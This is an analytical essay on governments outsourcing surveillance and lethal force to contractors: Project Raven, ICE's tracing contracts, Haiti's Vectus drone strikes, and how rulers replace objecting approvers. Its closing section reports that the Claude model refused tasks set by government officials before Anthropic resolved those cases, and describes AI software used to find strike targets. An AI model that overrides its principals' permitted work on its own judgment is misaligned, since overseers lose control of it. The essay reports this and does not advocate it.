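The State Department's licence had been the closest thing to an outside check, although it covered CyberPoint's services in general and did not require approval for each one. That check ended when the UAE moved the contract to another firm, though nothing in the settlement shows that it changed firms for that reason.

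DarkMatter used higher pay to attract staff. There is no sign that it paid them per device hacked, so pay by output can't explain why they went along with the work.

### What the managers lost

Prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to break export controls and computer crime laws, then agreed to drop the charges if the men met certain conditions for three years. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. The Justice Department called the agreement the first of its kind, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*.

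Each man's payment equals prosecutors' minimum estimate of what he gained from the work after US income tax. By that estimate, the settlement took back the men's earnings but added no fine. A manager who expected this outcome would have had little financial reason to refuse DarkMatter's offer, especially since he had a good chance of not being caught.

The other conditions were more severe. The men had to give up their security clearances, promise never to seek new American ones, and help the FBI. They could never again work for UAE security agencies or for firms that hack on those agencies' behalf. These terms ended the career of anyone who hoped to return to American intelligence work, but would matter less to someone who planned to stay abroad in another line of business.

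The State Department also barred Baier from dealing in controlled military technology for at least three years, under a settlement in which he neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The department said it would have refused to license some of what he did, so a license application in 2016 might have stopped part of the work before it started.

### ICE's plan for 28 analysts

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds, arrests and deports immigrants for the US government. In October 2025, WIRED's *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down* reported that the agency wanted nearly 30 private analysts to search social media and other sources for people to arrest. ICE set out the details in a draft *Performance Work Statement* (2025), which it published to find out which firms were interested.

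ICE planned to place 12 contractors at its targeting centre in Williston, Vermont, and 16 at another in Santa Ana, California. The California team would work around the clock, while the Vermont team would work weekdays, with some staff on call. Both centres had already used contract analysts. HigherGov lists an earlier contract for analysts in California that could run until February 2025, and VTDigger (2025) noted that the plans for the new contract mentioned an existing contractor, without naming it.

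Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, reports that the Williston centre investigated referrals of 4.6 million people in the 2023 fiscal year. According to HSToday, the California centre reviews fingerprint matches from police bookings and helps issue detainers, which ask a jail to hold a person for ICE.

Under the draft, an analyst would receive a case, search for the person and enter the results in ICE's system. A basic file, which ICE calls a lead, would include addresses, vehicles, workplaces and associates, with photographs where relevant. ICE could also ask for an "enhanced" lead, which would involve a deeper search of social media and the person's contacts. Deadlines would depend on the priority of the case.

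| Priority | Examples | Basic lead | Initial enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | National security threats, people convicted of murder or rape, escapees | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| High | People convicted of a violent felony or of three felonies of any kind | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Normal | People convicted of a non-violent felony or a violent misdemeanour | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Low | People convicted of a non-violent misdemeanour, or with many arrests but no conviction | 8 hours | 8 hours |

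Analysts could use commercial databases such as CLEAR and Accurint, several government databases and public posts on sites from Facebook to TikTok. The firm could also spend up to $1.1 million of ICE's money a year on extra subscriptions. Outside approved databases, analysts could use only public sources. They could not impersonate a real user or contact the people whose posts they read. They were much more restricted than Raven's staff, whose methods included stealing passwords.

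Federal employees at the centre would review a lead's "accuracy, quality and completeness" before it reached an ICE field office, which would then decide what to do with it. ICE officers can usually make immigration arrests on a warrant signed by an immigration official rather than a judge, so the agency seeking the arrest also approves it.

The federal reviewers could check far more than the ground commander in Uruzgan could, because they would have the whole file and could search many of the same databases. But the draft sets no minimum time for a review and no number of reviewers, and checking that a man still lives at an address takes longer than spotting an empty field. The contractor's managers would also teach research techniques to government employees, some of whom might be reviewing the firm's work.

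ICE planned for the new contract to begin full operation on 7 July 2026 and run for up to five years. It is unclear whether the agency awarded it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* lists no step after the October 2025 request, but a tracking site can miss an award. ICE did not answer Romo's specific questions about the work at the Williston offices when she covered protests there for NPR in *Vermont is home to two of ICE's surveillance facilities* (Romo, 2026).

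### Checking 1.5 million addresses

ICE did go ahead with a larger programme to check where people live and work. This is called skip tracing, and debt collectors and private investigators have long done it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In its autumn 2025 *Request for Information*, ICE proposed giving each firm 10,000 names at a time. The firm would search records and social media, visit the address if necessary, and send ICE time-stamped photographs of the home or workplace within 90 days. For an extra fee, it might also deliver official documents.

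By 19 November ICE had expanded the plan to about 1.5 million cases, with about 50,000 a month for each firm, according to HigherGov's *Skip Tracing Services* (2025). The agency had also deleted a passage that would have given some of the firms' staff access to its databases and required them to pass a government background check. Instead, the firms would receive exported case files, according to a WIRED report summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*. The change protects ICE's databases but may mean less vetting for people who visit immigrants' homes.

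Just before Christmas, ICE signed contracts with 13 firms. Scripps News' *Small companies score big contracts to search for undocumented immigrants* reported that the contracts could be worth a combined $1.2 billion over two years. If ICE spent all of that on the 1.5 million cases, it would pay $800 a case.

ICE has ordered much less work than the possible maximum. HigherGov's *DHS ICE Skip Tracing Services* recorded $19.0 million in orders in early February 2026. In August, ICE ordered another $57.1 million of work from 14 firms, with each order about three times the firm's first, according to La Opinión's *ICE triplica el gasto y destina $57.1 millones a empresas* (2026). *Follow the Money* (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026) found about the same August total in federal contracting records. If there were no other orders, ICE had committed about $76 million, or 6% of the maximum.

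Some of the firms have little experience of government work. Scripps News found that one of them, Fraud Inc., operated from an apartment in Texas, and that another, Gravitas, had specialised in insurance cases. ICE didn't answer questions about how it had chosen the firms. A home-based firm may struggle to protect thousands of immigrants' personal records, though a small office isn't evidence of bad work, and finding people is ordinary work for private investigators.

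House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) also questioned ICE's vetting of Edge Ops, which won a $12.2 million contract for analytical work in April. They wrote that the firm's staff and credentials appeared to be fabricated. The allegation comes from the administration's political opponents, and Edge Ops is not one of the firms reported to be tracing addresses.

### Paying for speed and volume

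ICE proposed bonuses for confirming an address at the first attempt, reporting within 48 hours, and finishing at least 90% of the caseload on time. It also proposed rewarding firms for making few errors and complying with the law. The signed contracts are not public, but WIRED reported that firms would earn a fixed price for each case plus bonuses for speed and accuracy. The president of Fraud Inc., one of the contractors, told Scripps News that he aimed to find as many immigrants as possible to take advantage of the bonuses.

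The risk is that a firm will report an uncertain address as a confirmed one. Suppose a tracer finds an address in a database and thinks it is 80% likely to be right. (These figures are invented.) A second visit would settle the matter but cost $60 and make the report too late for a $40 bonus. If ICE discovers half of all wrong addresses, the chance of getting caught is:

20% × 50% = 10%

The second visit then costs the firm $100 to avoid a 10% chance of a penalty, so it is worth making only if the penalty is more than $1,000. A bonus for accuracy helps, but only if ICE finds out which addresses were wrong. Officers will discover some errors when they knock on the door, but they may never discover others because they might assume the person has moved.

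ICE's proposed definitions reduce the temptation a little. A firm could also "verify" an address by reporting that the person did not live there or that its visit was inconclusive, so an honest negative result might count as finished work. But the first-attempt bonus was for confirming the person's home or workplace.

The 28 planned analysts would also have had targets, though the draft mentions no bonuses for them. They would have had to meet the deadlines for at least 75% of cases, and each analyst would have had to refer at least 35% of the cases assigned to them each month. An analyst with 100 cases, only 25 of which produced good leads, might be tempted to refer ten weak ones to reach the required 35.

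Referrals include people who have died, left the country or gone to prison, so that target is not simply an arrest quota. The firm could also warn ICE if it expected to fall short. Another target was an error or rework rate below 5%, "per supervisor review", but it is unclear whether the supervisor would work for ICE or the firm. The target would offer much less protection if the firm's own managers counted its errors.

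### Do government officers still decide?

ICE can defend these contracts by arguing that private staff only do research and government officers make the decisions. The test for inherently governmental functions supports this argument, as does the draft's requirement that federal employees review each lead. For the address checks, ICE proposed that its own staff would receive the firm's evidence, then either close the case or ask the firm to deliver documents. Contractors have no power to make arrests under either arrangement.

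The defence is stronger here than in drone warfare, because an officer can check a person's identity before making an arrest, while a missile crew can't undo a mistaken strike. But an officer who relies on a wrong address is already at someone else's home before checking anyone's identity, and a photograph of a house doesn't show who lives there. The officer may frighten the people inside, or question and arrest someone who was not the target.

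Sharon Bradford Franklin, a former chair of a federal board on privacy and civil liberties, told Scripps News that outsourcing this surveillance increases the risk of abuse because "there are rules that simply don't apply" to the companies. The companies must obey the law, but Project Salt Box, which tracks immigration contracts, notes that the work statement doesn't explain how ICE will check that they do. That is a reasonable criticism of the published terms, though ICE may have unpublished checks.

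A separate ICE programme shows how much an agency's request can affect what contractors collect. The Monitor's *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'* reports that the agency sought contractors to write daily reports on "negative references to ICE". Even if government staff review every report, contractors given that request are likely to collect lawful criticism along with threats.

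The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, says it is protecting officers from violence. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that ICE's methods respect the Constitution, according to *How ICE Is Weaponizing Social Media Against Its Critics*, the version of the article published in Hindustan Times. The Journal identified ten people who had challenged the department's attempts to unmask them. Judges upheld four of the demands, the department dropped three, and three were still undecided. Courts can check ICE when it needs a company to reveal a user's name, but contractors can read public posts without a judge's approval.

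### Law, secrecy and leaving

| | Raven at DarkMatter | ICE's planned analysts | ICE's address tracers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A UAE government agency | ICE reviewers, then a field office | ICE staff |
| Who takes the last step | The firm's staff | ICE officers | ICE officers |
| What the approver can check | The stolen data, after the hack | The file and many of the sources behind it | Photographs, documents and visit reports |
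| Does pay depend on output? | No sign of it | Targets, but no stated bonus | Very probably |

Years later, American law reached the Raven managers because they had been Americans for at least part of the time and had used American companies' products and servers. The ICE contractors work in the United States, where someone whose home they photograph can complain to state officials or try to sue the firm. An immigrant without legal status may be too afraid to do either.

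Both clients kept a great deal secret. The public has reliable details about Raven mainly because prosecutors published them after the work ended. ICE published its draft requirements in advance, so journalists and civil liberties groups could criticise the bonuses before any firm signed, but it has since kept the contracts private. In the privacy assessment for its separate monitoring of social media, ICE says it will not directly notify the people whose information it collects.

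The Raven staff could refuse to move to DarkMatter, but refusing meant turning down higher pay. A small tracing firm with insurance clients can give up ICE work more easily than one that has hired staff for it. Workers who report misconduct may also have some protection under whistleblower law.

When a whole firm leaves, the work may continue under a new owner. Capgemini's French parent announced in February 2026 that it would sell its US government subsidiary, after criticism of the ICE contract and difficulty overseeing some of the unit's operations, according to MundoNow's *ICE Immigrant Tracking Contracts Reach $57.1 Million* (2026). In August that subsidiary received the largest tracing order, worth $14.5 million. A sale might protect the parent's reputation, but the client could keep the same people, as it could in Raven when the staff changed firms.

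### The contractor's part and the client's

The client chose the targets in both cases. The UAE would have had the same enemies without DarkMatter, and ICE the same priorities without its contractors. Most of the secrecy also came from the client, though contracting can add to it.

Contracting gave the UAE hacking skills that it apparently couldn't find at home. DarkMatter could not run the operations until it hired Americans whom the US government had trained. Contracting also let the UAE keep the team while replacing an employer that was trying to follow American rules with one that ignored them.

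ICE already had employees who traced people, so contracting mainly let it add more tracers quickly. Contracting partly explains the bonuses, because paying a firm for each address is simpler than paying a federal employee that way. But ICE chose to propose them when it could have paid the same firms by the hour, and it could still set targets for its own staff that encouraged the same haste.

ICE could reduce the risk without ending the contracts. Its employees could recheck a random sample of addresses from each firm, and ICE could withhold bonuses until it had the results. This would take some of the staff time ICE hoped to save, and firms would wait longer for their bonuses. But ICE would learn each firm's error rate, which it would need anyway to decide who gets the next order.

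## Does contracting make it easier to pick compliant approvers?

Packing a post means choosing its holder so that approval is certain. A ruler can pack posts with officers or civil servants, but contracting makes this somewhat easier because a contract brings in a whole team at once and expires unless the government renews it. In Project Raven, the UAE replaced the contracting firm and kept much of the team, although no evidence shows that it did so to get around a refusal.

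American rules allow only officials to approve a strike, but contractors can hold jobs that shape the decision, such as screener. In other countries, they may also serve as the pilots needed to carry out an attack. A ruler who doesn't answer to a working parliament may be able to let contractors approve strikes as well.

### Building a willing team

Suppose a ruler wants a team to kill suspects with drones in a crowded city, and he expects some of his own officers to object. If the job description is frank about the work, people who would object don't apply, and nobody has to ask them why. He then chooses a firm that has done similar work and lets it recruit the staff, so he never learns who turned the job down.

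If an employee objects after starting, the firm can send him home and fly in someone else. When the contract ends, the ruler renews it if the firm has given him what he wanted. Otherwise he can let it lapse without giving a reason.

The table compares these steps with the way the US military fills its posts.

| Step | Through a firm | In the US military |
|---|---|---|
| Write the job description | Takes days or weeks. Outsiders see it only if the government publishes it. A contracting officer or agency lawyer can object | Most posts already exist. Changing a senior one can take months, and some changes need Congress |
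| Choose who gets the job | Takes months with open bidding, but days in an emergency. Rival firms can protest if they hear about it | Boards pick officers for promotion, and the Senate confirms senior appointments on the public record |
| Recruit the rest of the team | Takes weeks. Only the firm sees who declines | The personnel system assigns people who joined before anyone knew about this task |
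| Replace someone who objects | Takes days and usually stays private. The firm can resist but has little reason to | A superior can relieve an officer the same day. Removing a senior one makes news, and the successor may need the Senate's consent |
| Reward the team | The government renews the contract, often yearly. Auditors or rivals may object | Superiors write evaluations, and a board with several members decides on promotion |

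Speed is only a limited advantage of contracting. A commander can relieve a military officer in an afternoon, and a deputy takes over at once. The military is slower than a contractor mainly when a ruler wants a permanent successor in a senior post or wants to replace a whole team.

Contracting can be slow too. In the United States, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which normally has 100 days to decide, and work on the contract often stops in the meantime. But American purchasing law has exceptions for urgent needs and for national security, and an official hiring a strike team would probably use one of them.

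The larger difference is that others are more likely to find out why an officer was removed than why a contractor was. An officer usually stays in the service for a while after a superior removes him, has colleagues who know the reason, and can answer questions from Congress. A contractor leaves, perhaps after signing a confidentiality agreement, and the government may have no record that he objected.

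### How many replacements does it take?

Suppose that 60% of the people qualified for an approval post would refuse to approve a particular strike. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.) If the ruler can't replace the approver, the chance that the strike is blocked is 0.6. If he can replace two people who refuse, all three must refuse to block it:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

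The chance that the strike goes ahead therefore rises from 40% to 78%. The next table gives the chance of blocking it for other numbers of people and other refusal rates.

| People the ruler can try | 60% would refuse | 90% would refuse | 99% would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 36% | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 5% | 53% | 94% |

Replacing people who refuse works best for a ruler when opinion is divided. If 90% would refuse, he would need to try 29 people to have a 95% chance of finding one who agrees. A shared belief that something is wrong therefore protects the victims better than the conscience of the person in the post.

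The calculation assumes independence, meaning that one person's refusal tells us nothing about what the next will do. This is unlikely to be true, because the candidates look at the same strike. Suppose half of the ruler's proposals are plainly bad, so that 90% of people would refuse them, and 30% would refuse the other half. The average is still 60%, but the chance that all three people refuse is:

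(0.9³ + 0.3³) ÷ 2 = 0.378, or about 38%

Fear has the opposite effect. If the second candidate has watched the first lose his job, her chance of refusing might fall to 40%, and the third candidate's to 20%. The chance that all three refuse would then be under 5%.

A ruler can also discourage people who would refuse from applying. Of 100 qualified people, 60 would refuse and 40 would agree. If a frank job description puts off 40 of the 60, only 20 of the remaining 60 applicants would refuse. The chance that the first person hired will refuse falls from 60% to 33%, which is slightly better for the ruler than replacing one person and doesn't require dismissing anyone. This is the best argument that contracting helps with packing, because a firm can recruit for one assignment, while the military recruits people for a career and assigns them later.

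The arithmetic also assumes that replacing an approver takes no time and carries no risk. If the target will leave a house in an hour, a day spent finding a new approver may save him. A surveillance operation that lasts for months gives the ruler much more time. Each person he removes might also talk to a journalist. If each has a 30% chance of doing so, removing two people brings the chance of exposure to 51%.

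### Packing posts in uniform

Officials can also fill uniformed posts with compliant people. In February 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he was replacing the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he didn't want military lawyers to act as roadblocks, and critics thought he wanted lawyers who would say yes.

These senior lawyers don't approve strikes and rarely advise on a particular one, but they lead the lawyers who give that advice, such as the captain in Kandahar who advised against the Uruzgan strike. A captain who has just seen his service's top lawyer dismissed may word his next objection more gently. Nobody outside the military can say how often that has happened, so the dismissals are better evidence of how easily a government can remove senior lawyers than of any change in junior lawyers' advice.

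The dismissals show that officials can pick compliant approvers without using contractors. Hegseth acted quickly, and having to confirm successors was only a modest obstacle because the president's party controlled the Senate. But the dismissals were national news within hours. If a firm had replaced three of its senior analysts that day, probably nobody outside the unit would have heard.

### Haiti's task force

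Haiti is the clearest recent case of a government hiring a firm to help kill people inside its own country. Armed gangs hold much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. According to experts reporting to the United Nations (2025), the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, created a task force in March 2025 that attacked the gangs with explosive drones and had support from foreign contractors. The contractors work for Vectus Global, a firm run by Erik Prince. He also founded Blackwater, whose guards carried out the Nisour Square shooting.

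Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. At least 60 of them, 43 adults and 17 children, were reportedly not members of criminal groups. No court had established that the other 1,183 were gang members.

The UN human rights office, quoted in *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61*, also counted 60 people killed who had no link to gangs. Its count included 13 children rather than 17, covered six fewer days, and included deaths from helicopter gunfire as well as drone strikes. The two counts probably draw on many of the same local reports, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

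The attacks have continued. In October, CNN's *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) put the total at over 2,000 strikes and 85 civilian deaths, based on UN reports. By December the strikes had slowed because the gangs had left some central districts, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). Il Post also calculated that each drone had killed about eight people, but this assumes one drone per operation, which is hard to reconcile with 2,000 strikes.

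On 20 September 2025, a gang leader in the Simon Pelé district was preparing to give children presents for his birthday when a drone exploded near the recreation complex where they had gathered. Human Rights Watch found that the explosion killed ten people who were not gang members, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. Any approver who knew about the party would have had an obvious reason to refuse the strike, but it is unclear whether the people behind it knew.

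Human Rights Watch also examined seven videos of strikes. Some people in them carried weapons, but none seemed to be attacking anyone or about to. Under the human rights rules that govern policing, officials may deliberately kill only when they can't otherwise protect someone's life, so many of these strikes look unlawful. Colonel Justin Gorkowski, who co-leads the Pentagon's oversight team for the UN-backed force in Haiti, told Congress that "this is a war situation". An approver would have more freedom to authorize strikes in a war. He also said the strikes were becoming more discriminating (The Straits Times' *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm*).

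### Who flies the drones and who approves the strikes?

Contractors probably fly at least some of the drones. Il Post reports that foreign contractors carry out the bombing alongside some Haitian police, and the UN human rights office says Vectus conducts the strikes. Paton Walsh and Hu watched an operation in which foreign contractors crewed the helicopters while drones exploded nearby. CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti* reports that the US ambassador confirmed Vectus had a contract to supply quadcopters.

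In August 2025 the firm described a more modest role, saying that a task force operating out of the prime minister's office was using its advice, according to the Miami Herald's *Haiti wants to hire private firm to collect border taxes*. Nobody has published the share of flights that Haitian police pilot, if they pilot any. Amnesty International's *Haiti* asks the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

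It is unknown who approves the strikes. Prince told Reuters that the drones flew in coordination with a task force led by the prime minister, according to TRT Español's *Empresa de Erik Prince, fundador de Blackwater, firma acuerdo para combatir grupos*, but the prime minister could lead the task force without approving each strike. Human Rights Watch called on the government to publish the command structure, but the prime minister, the police and Vectus did not answer its requests for comment. In September, Antenor (2026), in *Haiti, Erik Prince, and the Cost of Privatized Security*, was still asking who authorises the strikes.

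The lesson from Haiti about picking compliant approvers depends on who approves the attacks. If a Vectus manager does, Haiti has contracted out the decision itself. If a police commander does, the contractors matter mainly because they are willing to carry out the attacks. The prime minister might also approve strikes personally, in which case he has no approver to pick and needs only pilots who won't refuse him.

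### One year or ten?

Reports differ on whether Haiti's contract lasts one year or ten. Prince told Reuters in August 2025 that he had signed a ten-year agreement to fight the gangs and help restore tax collection. The same week, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) described a one-year deal that would bring in nearly 200 people.

The firm has two deals. Its spokesman told the Miami Herald that it had a year-long programme against the gangs and a longer role advising on revenue. *Haiti’s Vectus Gamble*, in a University of Miami law review, also describes two parallel agreements.

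| | Security contract | Border contract |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year, from March 2025 | Ten years |
| Firm named | Windward Wyoming, reportedly linked to Prince | A consortium led by Evergreen, reportedly with ties to Vectus |
| Reported price | About $45 million to $52 million | $13.6 million at the start, then a share of customs income |
| Latest public position | Vectus still at work in December 2026, on unpublished terms | Approved, with the first payment still due in June 2026 |

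Most of the details come from the Haitian human rights group Fondasyon Je Klere, whose findings Blaise (2026) summarises in *Haitian PM slammed for signing millions in foreign contracts that ‘undermine sovereignty’*. The Haitian Times had not independently verified those findings. The border terms remain disputed. The group says the consortium would get 20% of customs revenue above a threshold for three years and 15% after that, plus 3% of the value of imports, while CNN reported a 10% share of new revenue.

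The border contract was still an unsigned draft when Prince said he had signed for ten years, according to *Details Revealed on Erik Prince's Proposed Customs and Border Modernization Contract* (Alphonse, 2025). The security contract was due to end in March 2026, but Vectus's men were fighting in the hills above the capital that September, and Il Post counted nearly 200 of them in December. Someone must have extended or replaced the contract, but there appears to be no public record of who did, for how long or at what price.

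### Who could have stopped the contracts?

Very few people in Haiti had both the power and the information to block the security contract. The country had no functioning parliament. A transitional council shared power with the prime minister until 7 February 2026, when executive power passed to the ministers he leads, according to the United Nations (2026). Fritz Alphonse Jean, who headed the council until August 2025, said he first learned of a ten-year arrangement from the press. He argued that such a contract needed a decision by the ministers and a public tender, HaitiLibre reported.

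The border contract did meet resistance. It went to Haiti's Court of Accounts in January 2026 (Alphonse, *Haiti Signs Border Control Contract with Evergreen-Led Consortium*, 2026). The court sent it back because of irregularities, then approved it. An anti-corruption group complained that there had been no tender (Le Relief Haiti, *The National Observatory for the Fight Against Corruption (ONLCC) Denounces the Opacity*, 2026). In June the lead firm posted a guarantee and was still waiting for its first payment (Le Nouvelliste, *Evergreen Provides a $13.6 Million Guarantee to the Haitian State*, 2026).

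The customs deal took at least ten months to go from a draft to a guarantee. There is no sign that procurement delayed the drone attacks, which were under way by 1 March 2025. Opponents didn't ask Haiti's anti-corruption unit to investigate the security contract until a year later, according to Le Relief Haiti's *Public Subsidy and Security Contracts*, and by then the government had paid most of the price. Procurement can be an obstacle to picking compliant approvers, but only when a government uses the ordinary process.

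The United States also had some power to intervene, because Vectus needed a State Department licence to export its services. But a department official told Reuters that the government had no oversight of the firm's operations. In July 2026 the Pentagon said it planned to formalise its coordination with the task force and Vectus. Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman, challenged the plan at a hearing and said he was increasing his oversight, according to Common Dreams' *Rep. Castro Urges Oversight of Erik Prince’s ‘Drone War’ in Haiti*.

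### A shortage of police or a fear of refusal?

The prime minister had a strong reason to hire Vectus even if every police officer in Haiti would have obeyed him. The UN's experts found that fighting on several fronts had stretched the police beyond their capacity. A Kenyan-led international mission meant to help them reached only about 40% of its planned 2,500 personnel. Prince told CNN that when his firm arrived, the police were losing a truck to ambushes every week. Vectus could supply helicopters and trained drone crews within months.

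Fondasyon Je Klere argues that Haiti could have built up its own forces instead. It estimates that $52 million would have paid more than 17,000 police officers or soldiers for a year, according to Le Relief Haiti's *Liquidation of National Sovereignty Through Leonine Contracts* (2026). But that figure covers only salaries, and the government would also have had to recruit, train and arm them. The gangs also made most of their gains faster than a police academy could have trained officers. The comparison is therefore a fair criticism of repeatedly renewing the contract, but a weaker criticism of its first year.

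Haiti's prime minister also seems to have already had police who were willing to use lethal force against gangs. The UN verified at least 3,497 deaths in operations led by the security forces between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, the Miami Herald reported. Human Rights Watch's count of drone deaths is roughly a third of that. Contractors in helicopters caused some of the other deaths, but the UN describes the ground operations mainly as the work of specialised police units.

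Foreign soldiers were also willing to use explosive drones. Troops from El Salvador brought their own when they arrived in late October 2026, and three of the soldiers died in an accident while handling one. The UN-backed Gang Suppression Force, however, says it uses drones only for reconnaissance. Armed forces can differ from one another as much as they differ from a private firm, and a government that can choose among several forces can give the work to the most willing one.

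Police officers who would storm a gang's street might still have refused to blow up a man at a party. Evidence that approvers in Haiti were picked for compliance would be an account of a police commander who rejected the drone plan before March 2025, or of a task force member who lost his place after objecting to a target. No such account has become public, but the police and the firm have said so little that this is only modest evidence that nobody objected.

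The contract may have affected the later strikes more than the decision to begin them. Fondasyon Je Klere says the firm had promised to neutralise several gang leaders and reopen major roads but had done neither. Human Rights Watch recorded 57 operations between November and 21 January, compared with 29 in the previous three months. With these promises unmet and its contract due to end in March, the firm had a reason to attack more often.

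However, the explanation may simply be that the firm had more money and equipment. According to Fondasyon Je Klere, Haiti paid it $20.89 million in November alone. The government may also have asked for more attacks. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the firm's pay depended on results.

### Why governments hire others to use force

Research on outsourced force suggests that rulers often hire firms for reasons other than fear that their own staff will refuse. The political scientist Deborah Avant argues in *The Market for Force* (2005) that hiring private forces tends to shift power towards the executive, because fewer people outside it have to agree and fewer learn what it is doing. She also argues that weak states have the most to gain from private force but are the least able to control it. Haiti fits both points. Vectus gave the government weapons and skills it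 lacked, and the country had no parliament to supervise their use.

Jon Michaels, an American law professor, comes closer to describing packing. In *Beyond Accountability* (2004), he warned that a president could use military contractors to escape limits set by Congress. His later book *Constitutional Coup* (2017) contrasts civil servants, whose job protection lets them resist political superiors, with contractors, who want the next contract and therefore have a reason to agree. The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it concerns American government in general and doesn't measure how often either group refuses. Military officers don't fit well into either group, since they have secure careers but can go to prison for disobedience.

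In *Outsourcing Repression* (2022), the political scientist Lynette Ong describes how local governments in China hired thugs to drive people out of homes that officials wanted to demolish. The thugs were cheap and officials could deny having sent them, but the thugs could also use more violence than officials wanted and turn residents against the government. Haiti's task force is official, so the prime minister can't disown it as easily, but the secrecy about who flies the drones and who approves each strike leaves him some room to avoid blame.

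A ruler who fears a parliament, a court or bad publicity has as much reason to hire a firm secretly as one who fears his own officers. A secret contract alone is therefore poor evidence that the ruler picked compliant approvers. But his motive may not matter much to the people under the drones, because a team hired to avoid parliament still consists of people who accepted the job knowing what it involved.

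### Would a firm risk its name?

A firm known for killing children should find it harder to win work, and concern for reputation does restrain some companies. The French company Capgemini, for example, decided to sell its US government subsidiary after criticism of the subsidiary's work for ICE.

However, when a cautious firm leaves, the work goes to firms with less to lose. A firm also protects the kind of reputation its clients value. Prince said of gang members that "the best place for them is in the ground", which might alarm a bank but reassure a government that wants them dead. Haiti hired Prince, Blackwater's founder, despite the company's record in Iraq, and he now promotes his work in Haiti to other struggling governments. A ruler may therefore be able to use reputation to find a willing firm.

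Individual contractors have reputations too, and some people would refuse to work for Prince because of his. His reputation has the same effect as a frank job description, since the people most likely to object are the least likely to apply.

### An approver the ruler can't replace

The arithmetic points to one remedy. Suppose a ruler can try three people in one approval post, which gives him a 78% chance of finding someone who agrees. If a judge with a fixed term must also approve the strike, and has the same 60% chance of refusing, the ruler's chance falls to:

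78% × 40% = 31%

The judge helps because the ruler can't replace her, whether the rest of the team are uniformed personnel or contractors. With a second approver whom he could also replace twice, he would have a 61% chance.

A judge would also block some justified strikes and delay others. Officers can't wait for her when a gang is ambushing a police truck. The rule would make more sense for planned attacks on a named person, where the task force has time to ask. A judge in Port-au-Prince would need protection, because the gangs could threaten her as easily as the government could.

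Naming the person who approves strikes would be a much smaller burden on Haiti. The State Department could make this a condition of Vectus's export licence, along with a record of anyone removed after objecting. Haiti might withhold the name from the public to protect that person, but it could still tell investigators. Vectus could look for helicopters and staff that need no American licence, but it would risk losing its closer ties with the Pentagon.

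## What changes when software does the analysis?

A ruler doesn't need to recruit or replace people for work that software can do. The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, made by the data firm Palantir, takes over part of the analysts' work. This gives suppliers a different kind of influence, because software that a whole headquarters uses is harder to replace than a difficult analyst, whom a unit can send home in the middle of a shift.

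The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. Google left the next year, and Palantir replaced it. According to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which should secure long-term funding, and the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map, so the figure shows that the military uses Maven widely but doesn't show how many targets it found.

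### From a detection to a commander

Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar and intelligence reports. Its computer vision software marks possible vehicles and people in images. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, compares the result to Google Earth. White dots on a map carry details such as an object's coordinates and whether it is friend or foe.

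A detection can then go into a "workflow", a queue of possible targets for military leaders to consider. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a March video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Sources told Lyngaas that Anthropic's AI model Claude also searched the data for possible targets in Iran.

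A detection becomes a nomination when a person or a program proposes it as a target. Craig Jones, a political geographer who has worked with people who nominate targets, told Democracy Now! that some of them work at bases in the United States. They pass their nominations to Central Command, which has to check that the intelligence is current. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says humans always make the final decision to shoot.

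| Task | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching video | Marks possible vehicles and people | Check the marks and look for what it missed |
| Comparing sources | Puts them on one map | Judge whether each source is right and current |
| Studying patterns of life | Looks for repeated movements and contacts | Decide what the pattern means |
| Nominating a target | Queues detections and may recommend some | Decide which ones to pass on |
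| Approving a strike | Nothing, according to the Pentagon | The commander decides |

Officials have shown the map and the queue in public, but the software's recommendations are less well documented. Nobody outside the military knows how many targets in Iran the software first suggested.

### What the supplier's staff do

Several defence contractors helped train Maven's algorithms, at first under the Pentagon's lead, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian harm. Anthropic's staff train Claude and have changed how it behaves for the government. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, mentions cases in which Claude refused tasks set by officials. Anthropic later resolved these cases.

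Palantir is known for sending engineers to work beside its customers, so its staff probably help headquarters configure Maven and fix it when it fails. OpenAI has said that engineers with security clearances will support its models at the Pentagon. But there appears to be no public evidence from 2026 that any company's employees sat in the cells that chose targets in Iran.

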